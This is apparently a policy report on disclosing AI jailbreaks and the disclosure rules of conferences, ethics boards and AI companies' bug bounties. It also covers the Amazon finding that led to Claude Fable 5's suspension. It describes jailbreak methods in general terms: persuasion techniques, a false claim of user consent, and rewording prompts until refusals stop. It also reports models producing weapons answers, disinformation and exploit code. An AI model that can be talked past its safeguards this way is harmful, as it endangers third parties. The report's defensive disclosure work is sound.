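Everyone in this process relies on what the authors have written. Review is anonymous, so a reviewer can't easily ask a company whether it received a report, and the rules require a statement rather than proof. An author could lie, but requiring an acknowledgement from the developer would be worse, because a company could then block a paper by ignoring its authors. Neither Schoene and Canca nor the health researchers got a proper answer from the companies whose chatbots had failed.

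### Machine-learning and language conferences, and journals

In its code of ethics, NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, says in a single sentence that authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. The code sets no deadline. Reviewers can flag a paper for ethics reviewers, who comment on it but can't reject it. In extreme cases, the programme chairs can reject it. NeurIPS can also investigate after publication and revoke a paper's published status.

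Relying on the owner's procedures works only if suitable ones exist. An author who followed one company's procedure exactly might be unable to warn two other affected companies if the confidentiality terms were like those Barton-Cooper encountered.

The other two large machine-learning conferences are vaguer. In its code of ethics, ICLR tells authors to avoid harm, and ICML asks for a statement on a paper's wider impact. Both can send a flagged paper to ethics reviewers, but neither sets a deadline for telling a developer about a flaw.

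A hate-speech dataset might well go to a natural language processing conference instead. Many of these use ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system with a responsible research checklist. The precautions the checklist suggests include gated release and publishing defences along with attacks, but they don't include telling the developer of an affected model.

Medical journals mostly follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which call for authors to state whether an ethics committee reviewed any research on people. The recommendations don't cover reporting a flaw to a software company, so the health researchers who reported one in 2023 did more than the recommendations require. Nature's editors can take outside advice on papers that might threaten security. They published the emergent misalignment article, which doesn't mention any report to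 OpenAI before publication.

| Venue | Must authors tell the developer? | By when | Who checks | If they haven't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Yes, unless they can justify waiting | Before submission | Reviewers and an ethics committee | Possible rejection |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Not stated directly; authors should consult the 2026 guidelines | Not stated | Reviewers | Possible rejection on ethical grounds |
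| IEEE S&P 2027 | Yes | Rebuttal deadline | Reviewers, and an ethics committee for flagged papers | Possible rejection and a wait before resubmitting |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Expected, through the USENIX 2026 policy | As for USENIX 2026 | Reviewers and track chairs | Possible rejection |
| NeurIPS 2026 | They "should" follow the owner's procedures | No deadline | Ethics reviewers, for flagged papers | Chairs may reject the paper or revoke its published status |
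| ACL Rolling Review | Not among its suggested precautions | No deadline | No specific check | No specific penalty |

### The same finding at two venues

Suppose the linguist submits two papers, one about the weapons jailbreak to IEEE S&P and one presenting her hateful sentences to the Evaluations and Datasets Track at NeurIPS.

A researcher submitting to IEEE S&P must state in an ethics field which companies she has told about the vulnerability and when. If she has told only one of three affected companies, a reviewer can ask about the others, and she has until the rebuttal deadline to contact them. If she doesn't, the conference may well reject the paper. The rule works as intended because everyone can see that the paper is about a vulnerability.

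A jailbreak found by accident might not qualify as a security paper. ACM CCS treats collections of examples and trial-and-error probing as out of scope, and an accidental bypass usually starts as trial and error. CCS also wants evidence that an attack works on more than one model, while USENIX asks for a description of the likely attacker and of how practical and general the attack is. To publish the finding, the researcher would have to test it on more models and more dangerous requests, although ten attempts could be enough for a report to the developers. The reviewers who know most about disclosure will therefore seldom see this kind of discovery unless somebody turns it into a full security study.

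The NeurIPS dataset track has the same requirements as the main conference, so the sentence about disclosure applies there too. But that sentence covers papers that expose a security vulnerability, and her paper is about detecting hate speech. She would have to recognise on her own that the prompt in her appendix exposed a vulnerability.

The NeurIPS 2026 Evaluations and Datasets Track requires authors to make their dataset available with a machine-readable description that includes information on responsible use. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) warns that reviewers will see a flag on any submission that lacks this information. The organisers would therefore be more likely to notice missing information than a jailbreak nobody had reported.

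A careful reviewer might still recognise the prompt and flag it, but by then every reviewer would have a copy, and so would the public if she had posted a preprint. If she had removed the prompt before submitting, the reviewers would have no reason to ask about it, and the companies might never hear of it.

Venues could help by asking on the submission form whether a commercial model refused requests while the authors were making the data and, if so, how they responded. Authors who had reworded a prompt until the refusals stopped would then have to consider whether they had found a bypass. Some would tick "no" without thinking, but the question would reach people who never read a security conference's rules.

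Neither security nor machine learning venues force authors to publish a dangerous prompt. For 2026 papers, USENIX let authors withhold material that attackers could use before defences were in place, provided they explained why. ACM CCS encourages redacted or partial versions so that reviewers can still judge the method. The NeurIPS dataset track accepts data behind gated access and lets reviewers see authors' names if the data sits on a university platform that would reveal them anyway.

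Sharing the prompt with reviewers in confidence is still risky. For 2027, USENIX wants authors to give reviewers even the material they won't publish, if at all possible. Authors have to share it through anonymous links that can't track visitors, which protects the reviewers' identities but prevents the author from knowing who has opened the file. This is acceptable for a set of hateful sentences, but if a jailbreak still works on three companies' models, it would be safer to share a redacted prompt with the number of successes and attempts, which would be enough for most reviewers.

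If a paper is ready before the bypass is fixed, authors can also ask USENIX to delay publication. Final versions from the first 2027 round are due on 14 January, and the conference can keep an accepted paper unpublished until it opens on 11 August. Those seven months would be enough for most fixes a developer could make to a hosted model.

### What ethics boards look at

University ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, protect the people who take part in research. They ask whether participants consented, what might harm them and who will see their data. Two experiments from 2025 show that these questions have little to do with a model's safeguards.

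Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's opinions on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where users invite others to argue with them. They posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments over about four months. Users did not know they were debating a machine, and some comments claimed invented identities, including that of a rape survivor. For some comments, the researchers first used a model to infer the user's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. The team estimated that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones.

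The researchers reportedly told the models, falsely, that the users had given informed consent. A model might refuse to profile strangers and secretly persuade them, and this statement removed an obvious reason for refusing, so it may have worked as a safeguard bypass. Testing this would require repeating the requests without the statement to see whether the models refused.

An ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand. According to the university, the committee called it exceptionally challenging and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The forum's moderators said that the team later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews,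 and the team decided not to publish.

The dispute was almost entirely about the people on the forum. It is unclear whether the committee saw the instructions to the models, and no report to the models' developers has become public. A committee that had read the instructions would have had good reason to object, because a false claim of consent matters to participants as well as developers.

The other experiment had no human participants. *Call Me a Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether techniques that persuade people also work on a chatbot. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. The model complied in 72% of conversations that used a persuasion technique and 33% of those that did not.

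This behavioural study also produced a finding about safeguards, because its techniques more than doubled the chatbot's rate of compliance. In the United States, an ethics board would normally have no role in such a study, because the only subject was a chatbot. It is unclear whether the team told OpenAI before publishing. The insults hardly needed a report, but the drug requests did, and OpenAI could have used the team's conversations to see which techniques worked best.

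A researcher can therefore satisfy an ethics board without anyone considering the bypass. In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX warned authors that a board's approval was not enough, since boards are not expected to understand security research well. It also told them not to rely on what similar papers had done, because the risks might have changed. Even so, researchers sometimes use board approval to decide who may see dangerous material, as Schoene and Canca did with their full transcripts. Approval shows that an applicant belongs to an institution that can hold them to account, but it is little evidence that they can store a working jailbreak safely.

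A board could still help the linguist with other parts of her project. If she pays people to label hateful sentences, it can ask how she will limit their exposure and whether they can stop without losing pay. The USENIX guidelines also cover harm to the research team, and say that junior members should be free to make the decisions that are right for them. A student who finds a model's answers about weapons while working on a supervisor's project may need the same freedom to report them.

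### What authors say they disclosed

Written rules are a poor guide to what researchers do. *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of ten security and privacy conferences since 2018 and a sample of their papers. Most of the calls for papers had no specific disclosure requirement. Yet 16 of 23 papers on security vulnerabilities reported telling everyone responsible, and one more reported telling some of them. Of 19 papers on breaches of privacy law, only four reported full disclosure and three partial disclosure.

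Security researchers evidently report by custom, regardless of each conference's rules. Linguists and psychologists don't share that custom, so a written rule would probably make more difference to them. The sample is small, though, and covers only what authors chose to mention.

Nobody appears to have published a similar count for jailbreak papers, and without one we can't know whether informing the developer is normal practice or an exception. A useful count would separate reports made before publication from later ones, and hosted models from open-weight ones.

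Koch and colleagues suggest that the two fields differ because security researchers can assume that someone will exploit an unfixed software flaw, whereas a breach of privacy law doesn't always harm anybody. The same reasoning may also apply to jailbreaks. A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions resembles the software flaw, while one that produces a mild insult is closer to a technical breach of the rules. A duty to report every such minor case would waste researchers' and developers' time.

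Individual papers differ widely in how they handle disclosure. Owiredu-Ashley's *ADVERSA* (March 2026) describes automated attacks on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He stated that he had notified none of the companies because the general approaches were already in the literature and he had found no new technical vulnerability. He withheld the successful prompts because their exact wording could help attackers.

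By contrast, before submitting their 2020 paper on thirteen defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model misclassify them), Tramèr and colleagues contacted the group behind each defence and offered to share code or examples so that it could check the results. All but one of the groups replied, and those that did agreed that the attacks worked. The attacks used only well-known tools, so by Owiredu-Ashley's reasoning there would have been nothing to report.

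The two cases differ somewhat. Tramèr and colleagues were writing to fellow academics named on the papers, so they didn't have to find the right inbox at a large company, and the main benefit was catching mistakes before publication. Their example still shows that an early message can improve a paper as well as protect users. A developer might have told Owiredu-Ashley that it allowed a supposedly harmful answer, or that it had already changed the model.

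### When the method is already known

There is a reasonable case for not reporting known methods. Developers employ people who read the literature, and a report that repeats a published paper adds to a queue in which staff may overlook something new. If every student who reproduced a known method had to notify several companies and wait, many small studies of safeguards would never appear. A company that has known about a weakness for years may also have decided to accept it.

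But a developer can know that a method exists without knowing that it works on its newest model. Four of the 15 conversations in ADVERSA ended in a successful jailbreak, on models that came out long after the methods did. A company could also test each published method separately and still miss a combination like Barton-Cooper's. Publication doesn't ensure a fix either. Copilot and Meta AI were still writing health disinformation 20 months after the researchers published their prompts.

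Withholding the prompts also weakens the argument that there was nothing to report. If the exact wording would help an attacker more than the existing literature does, it would help a developer too. Owiredu-Ashley offered the full material to researchers who asked for it, so he could have sent the same files to three companies with little extra work. He also announced the release of the model he had trained to write attack prompts, which gave the companies another reason to want a warning.

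Software researchers sometimes have good reason to skip a report. One paper in the sample studied by Koch and colleagues explained that every flaw it found was already fixed in the latest version of the software. A fix removes the need for a report because users can protect themselves by updating. Users can't protect themselves this way from a jailbreak that is known but still works.

An accidental finder is also poorly equipped to judge whether a bypass is already known. The linguist has never read the jailbreak literature, and her prompt may combine several published methods she doesn't recognise. If the rules exempted known methods, she would have to learn the field to decide whether hers was exempt. It would be simpler for her to report any prompt that still gets seriously harmful answers from a current model. A short message would be enough for a familiar method, and she would not need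 to delay her paper if it left out the prompt.

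## What AI companies accept through bug bounties and reporting channels

Before the linguist can contact the companies, she has to find out whether each one accepts reports of jailbreaks. Few companies make this clear in their rules. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the disclosure rules of 264 companies that build AI products, from developers of large models to makers of data-analysis software. They took the companies from lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each company's rules on its website, on bug bounty platforms and in the standard file where websites name a security contact.

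The paper found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 21 gave only a contact such as an email address. Only 48, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their rules, although the paper's later grouping of the companies implies 53. Among developers of large models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI.

The figures on jailbreaks come from far fewer companies. Eleven mentioned jailbreaks and three of those accepted reports of them, which gives the paper's figure of 27%. So only about 1% of the 264 companies explicitly invited jailbreak reports, and one company changing its policy would move the 27% by nine points. Ten companies mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker steals a model or copies it by querying it, and nine of those (90%) accepted reports of it. Even with such small numbers, the gap between the two is wide. The likely explanation is that model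 extraction takes the developer's intellectual property, while a jailbreak mostly harms people outside the company. Google gave the loss of intellectual property as its reason for accepting extraction reports.

Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three groups. They call 46 of them proactive because they specify which AI reports they want or where else to send them. The 115 silent companies have a reporting channel but don't mention AI, so a finder has to guess whether they accept AI reports. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, was in this group but has still fixed AI flaws. The other 103 companies are labelled restrictive, but only seven of them refuse AI reports. The remaining 96 have no channel, and many may be too young to have set one up.

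The study lists Google among the nine companies most supportive of AI reports, but Google excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI was in a less welcoming subgroup, which paid nothing for AI reports and directed people to a form or an email address. The study's data end in August 2025, and OpenAI has changed its rules since.

### OpenAI's public and private bounties

When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, it paid for flaws in its software but ruled problems with the content of model answers out of scope. Piao and colleagues quote its explanation that such problems are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

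In March 2026 OpenAI added a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm but aren't security flaws in the usual sense. It covered AI agents that an outsider can hijack, leaks of the company's own secrets, and ways of evading account bans (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks stayed out of scope, such as those that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine.

The linguist's weapons answers are more serious than that, and the rules give them a small chance of a reward. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and can be fixed in discrete steps. She could show the harm but could hardly specify the steps. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company as saying it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements", and a request to make the model refuse more reliably might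 well count as one. Her report would at least reach people who work on safety, because staff from OpenAI's safety and security programmes sort the submissions together.

Few people seem to have earned much from the programme. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the first half of 2026, reported six rewarded findings and an average recent payout of $250, the minimum. Its author thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. But OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or why, so outsiders can't tell whether it received few good reports or rejected many.

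OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in private programmes. In July 2026 it made a temporary biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. To win that reward, a participant needs a universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer a set of biosafety questions OpenAI has chosen. The company may pay less for a partial success. It takes applications all year and asks for the applicant's name, affiliation and experience (OpenAI, 2026). Accepted applicants must sign a confidentiality agreement.

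Rewards for software flaws have risen further since then. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in November that it would pay nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, more than three times the biology reward. But among 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, Piao and colleagues found that only four paid less than for ordinary flaws, while 20 paid the same and nine generally paid more.

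### Anthropic's closed and open channels

Anthropic was already paying invited researchers to find safety problems in its released models. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered them up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of a safeguard that the company had not yet released. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got answers to a set number of harmful questions. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that Anthropic would accept only repeatable flaws that produced a variety of bad outputs.

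These contests mainly tested new classifiers. In the first, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions, and none of the 183 active participants found one jailbreak that worked on all of them. In February 2025 it put a later version on the open web for about a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, from the company that hosts Anthropic's bounties, reports that 339 people took part and four teams shared $55,000. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. The invited group in the first contest had not found one, but they were testing a different version of the system.

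In May 2025, Anthropic made its bug bounty invitation-only again and offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Anthropic, 2025). By the first half of 2026 the top reward had reached $35,000, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post. Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement. Its central term, quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, bars participants from disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent, even after the company has resolved it. OpenAI's equivalent agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

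In summer 2026, after the US government intervened over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the channel as open to anyone, with no confidentiality agreement and no payment.

| Channel | Who can submit | Top reward | Publishing | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
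| OpenAI biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Confidentiality agreement covers all findings | Unclear |
| Anthropic weapons-related bounty | Invited or accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic cyber channel | Anyone | Unpaid | Allowed once the finder and Anthropic agree on timing | Allowed |
| Anthropic email address for jailbreaks | Anyone | None stated | Company asks finders to wait for its written confirmation | Allowed |

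Confidentiality agreements are useful because a jailbreak for biological weapons could do great harm if it became public before a fix, and a promise from strangers gives little assurance without some legal force. A temporary embargo would serve the same purpose. Under a permanent agreement, a participant can't warn the public that a company has left a flaw in place for a year. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness, which matters most for the universal jailbreaks these programmes are meant to find.

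Anthropic's cyber channel shows that a company can do without such an agreement for at least one kind of danger, though the same terms may not suit biology. After a cyber jailbreak becomes public, developers can often fix the programs it was used to attack, but there is no comparable fix to protect people from a pathogen. That difference could justify a longer embargo for biology or stricter limits on publishing the model's answers, but it doesn't explain why the finder should need permission to warn a second AI company.

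The agreements also discourage some of the people the companies want to attract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe largely critical reactions to OpenAI's biology bounty on the technology forum Hacker News, including one from a commenter who was interested in the subject but thought the agreement was a lot to ask. Forum comments are a poor measure of how many experts stayed away, but it is easy to understand why an academic would object, because she would be giving up the right to publish for a chance of payment. If the linguist joined a private programme after finding her prompt, a term covering prompts and completions might even apply to the dataset she made with it. She should get a written answer on this before signing.

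### The terms of an ordinary email to Anthropic

Anthropic's main public bounty covers flaws in its code and infrastructure, and excludes jailbreaks. But under the rules of May 2026, the company asks people to report jailbreaks by email, with enough detail for it to reproduce them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they say that a researcher outside the private programmes has nowhere safe to send a weapons jailbreak. Email is still a weak substitute for a programme, because the sender has no case number to follow and no published scale for predicting how the company will judge the report.

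The sender also gets less legal protection than the rules seem to offer. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its guidelines. Those guidelines describe someone who tests its systems solely to find and report a vulnerability, but the linguist was making a dataset. They also forbid researchers to keep any data they collect, which, read literally, would include her hateful sentences. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of models, although the same page invites jailbreak reports.

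Anthropic seems very unlikely to sue anyone who accepts that invitation. But the promise doesn't mention account bans, which are a more realistic danger. Two-thirds of the AI-specific policies that Piao and colleagues studied had some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of policies that didn't mention AI. If a company's safe harbour depends on the scope of its rules, and those rules exclude jailbreaks, people who find jailbreaks can't be sure it covers them.

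Anthropic's policy on publication is another weak point. The company says it supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to disclose a flaw publicly until it confirms in writing that they may. The policy sets no date after which silence counts as permission. Anthropic sets 30- and 45-day limits for flaws it reports to others, but these don't generally cover reports it receives. A finder can reasonably propose a 45-day limit in her first email. She doesn't have to wait before telling other affected companies, since the disclosure policy asks for a separate report to each of them.

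A recent complaint suggests why the missing date matters. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an automated Greek news summary of 5 December, a researcher reported two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked them as resolved. A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, he retried one with the same prompts and it still worked. He says the company didn't answer his emails. This is one person's account, and a model can refuse a prompt for months and then fail again after an update. Either way, a finder who published because the report was marked "resolved" would have released a working jailbreak.

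### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google pays outsiders to report some AI flaws, with a top reward of $20,000 according to the Effective Altruism Forum post. It accepts reports of attacks that make an AI system act against its user, leak private emails or reveal a model's parameters. It won't pay for a prompt that gets the model to write forbidden content, and it prefers people to report such content through the product itself.

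Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried to report a safeguard bypass through a Google AI product. They could press a thumbs-down button beside an answer and label it offensive or unsafe, or say that the system had taken a harmful action. Google didn't acknowledge the complaint or give them a way to track it. The product also had a form for reporting illegal content, where Google asked why the answer was unlawful in the user's country and warned that submitting the form didn't guarantee any action. Neither route let them explain the method used to get an answer.

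This arrangement may work well enough for an ordinary user who sees one abusive reply. A company can learn from many such complaints which subjects its model handles badly. A universal jailbreak is different because the same prompt can produce many other harmful answers. If Google blocked one answer but never learned the method, the linguist's prompt would still work on the next question.

Meta and xAI also exclude jailbreaks from their bounties, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Piao and colleagues quote one of Meta's reasons from its rules, that some AI problems "cannot consistently be reproduced". xAI's rules list a safety email address for problems with its models, but Barton-Cooper got only an automatic reply from it.

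It is less clear whether Microsoft would accept a report of a prompt that merely produces dangerous text. Microsoft publishes a separate severity scale for AI flaws, and it had revised its rules on them more often than any other company in the study by Piao and colleagues. Piao and colleagues count it among the nine most supportive companies, but the examples they quote concern inputs that make a model behave in a highly unexpected way.

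### Reasons for exclusion, and replies

Companies most often reject AI reports because the finder hasn't shown real impact. Eight companies in the study by Piao and colleagues gave this reason. Seven said the reported behaviour was expected, five said it was hard to reproduce, and only two said they couldn't fix it.

OpenAI and Google have nonetheless stressed the argument about fixes. Google told researchers that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible, and that dealing with them takes long-term work across several disciplines. This is probably true of jailbreaks as a class, but it is a weaker reason for refusing a report of a particular jailbreak, which a filter can often block. OpenAI's biology bounty also weakens the argument it made in 2023. OpenAI pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, so it must expect to learn something useful from one even without a complete fix.

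Google has also said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is a sensible test for ordinary software, where someone who can damage only their own account is no threat to others. It fails when the output can be used outside the session. If someone gets instructions for a weapon, for example, the potential victims may never have used the product.

Trivial reports are a more practical worry, because anyone can produce a rude answer and ask for money, and every report takes staff time. Anthropic kept its early programmes invite-only partly so that it could respond promptly. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, and letting a language model do some of the grading. Published examples would especially help someone who finds a bypass by accident, because she has no colleagues who know what each company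 usually accepts. Automated grading is riskier, because a model could wrongly dismiss her email as trivial and leave her without a reply.

A company could also limit a public channel by subject and severity. Anthropic tried something like this in May 2025, when it invited the public to report universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that were circulating on social media and forums. The public form included a test question that the jailbreak had to answer, and Anthropic promised a reply within seven days if it succeeded. The test would remove most trivial reports, but it requires the finder to generate dangerous text. It would be safer for someone with no training in biology to send the prompt and let the company run the test.

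Requiring reproducibility is fair if the threshold is sensible, since a company needs enough successes to confirm the problem. OpenAI asks that attacks on its agents succeed at least half the time. Applying that threshold to jailbreaks would miss dangerous ones, because an attacker may need only one success. A prompt that works one time in ten has about an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts.

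Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies may also avoid acknowledging reports for fear of lawsuits, though no company would say so publicly. Legal scholars have warned that a record of known risks could help people who later sue the developer. This incentive exists, but nobody has shown that it explains any particular silence. Outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a staff shortage or a neglected inbox.

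### A report sent from Microsoft to OpenAI

A company that accepts a finder's report may still send the finder elsewhere, because many AI products run on another company's model. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies selling such products either pass relevant reports to the model's developer or tell finders whose model it is.

In late 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, was testing image generators in his own time. He believed he had found a way round the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that Microsoft used in its own image generator. By his account, he reported the flaw inside Microsoft, which told him to take it to OpenAI, and he did so but heard nothing back.

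On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3 until it had dealt with the risk. He later wrote that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete the letter, and that he complied without getting an explanation. At the end of January 2024, after fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread online, he described all this in a letter to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state.

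OpenAI said it had investigated Jones's report as soon as it arrived on 1 December and had concluded that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said much the same about its own products. Both companies may have closed a report of a working bypass, but outsiders couldn't check because Jones had rightly kept the technique private. If the companies were correct, a short reply in December explaining why might have prevented the public dispute.

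Jones wrote again in March, this time to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. He now complained more broadly that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures even in response to fairly innocent requests. After CNBC reported on the complaint, Microsoft began blocking some of the prompts. Microsoft had earlier sent Jones to OpenAI, but it could evidently change its own product without waiting for OpenAI to change the model.

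Unlike the linguist, he was an employee with access to internal channels, and he knew that his employer's product used DALL-E 3. But his employer could also tell him to take down a public letter. An outsider is freer to publish but less likely to find the right team. Neither he nor the linguist had anyone who would take responsibility for the report across both companies.

### Where an uninvited finder can send a report

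If the linguist has no invitation to a private programme and wants to warn every company whose model answers her weapons questions, she should write to all of them before applying for any bounty. Otherwise, a confidentiality agreement could restrict whom she may tell. Her first message can describe the problem and ask for a secure way to send the full prompt, which is safer than sending a working jailbreak to an inbox that may be unmonitored.

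Anthropic is the easiest to reach. If the prompt gets help with cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5, she can use the open channel on HackerOne. For other jailbreaks, the public bounty rules list a mailbox called "modelbugbounty", while the older disclosure policy and Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments list "usersafety". She loses nothing by writing to both. She shouldn't use the security form for a chemical weapons jailbreak, because that programme excludes it and staff might close the report without passing it on.

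She can submit the finding to OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which the security platform Bugcrowd hosts, and ask for the case-by-case exception. The report should open with the weapons answers and the number of successful attempts. If it opens with hateful sentences, the person sorting reports might mistake it for an ordinary content complaint. She can also apply to the biology programme if her prompt works on biological questions, but a linguist with no record in security or biology may not be accepted, and the company still needs the warning if she isn't.

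xAI has its safety mailbox. She should keep a copy of what she sent and the date, and decide in advance how long she will wait before treating silence as an answer.

Google and Meta offer her less. She can use the feedback buttons to flag the individual answer, but she shouldn't assume that anyone has received the method. Google's AI bounty considers other security or abuse problems at its discretion, so she could also submit a brief report there and expect a rejection. The same approach makes sense for Meta's bounty. A rejection would show that a person had seen the report, and she could ask that person where to send it. 0din, a bounty that Mozilla started in 2024, accepts certain jailbreaks in models from several companies. Before sending a working prompt to an intermediary like this, she should ask which developers and other parties will receive it.

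A researcher who finds a bypass in a Microsoft product should try the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles the company's vulnerability reports, and name the exact product in which the prompt worked. If she knows the product runs on another company's model, she should also report to that company and tell each company that the other has the report.

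## The Amazon report that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

Most of the finders described so far struggled to get a reply. In June 2026, by contrast, security researchers at Amazon reported a bypass in Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and within days a US government order led Anthropic to take the model offline worldwide. The researchers were testing the safeguards on purpose, but their case matters to accidental finders because it shows what can happen when someone reports a bypass and people disagree about how serious it is.

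### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive security programme. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

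Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

On Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Soon after 5 p.m. in Washington, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls by letter. Anthropic then needed government approval to offer them to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its non-American staff. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

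The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a fragile truce.

Accounts differ on why Amazon spoke to the government. Herrera and Nolan's sources describe a chance remark on a call that had already been arranged. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called officials to share its findings, and that at least five other companies also called them. Nolan's (2026) *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. All three accounts could be partly true, but it remains unclear whether Amazon volunteered the report.

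The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source at the company told Axios that the 90-minute demand came with no details of the threat. Officials said they had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5.

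*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, records Anthropic's complaint that it had received only "verbal evidence". But the company seems to have had Amazon's written report by then, because it had apparently already asked an outside expert to review it, so the complaint was probably about what the government had shown Anthropic.

Some officials may have wanted export controls anyway. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic for months over military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the bypass, but found no indication of the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said officials never raised the suspicion.

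### The dispute over severity

Officials had some reason to act quickly. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and it relied on Fable 5's safeguards to make the release acceptable. Once someone had bypassed them, nobody could work out in a few hours how much further an attacker might go. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amazon was mainly concerned about the model writing proofs of concept, which are code that demonstrates an exploit. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies.

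The order was poorly suited to that concern. It restricted foreign nationals, although an American could misuse the bypass just as easily. It also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass.

Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer can provide. In June, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains. The UK's AI Security Institute had already found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours of testing, and Anthropic disclosed this in the model's documentation.

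Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It said Amazon's finding fell within this "safety margin".

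These tests show that other models could match what Amazon demonstrated, but not the most an attacker could have got from Fable 5 with the same technique. Amazon's researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Answers are easy to check on such code, but they provide little evidence about flaws that only the strongest models can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe trying the technique on harder code, which would have directly addressed the government's main worry.

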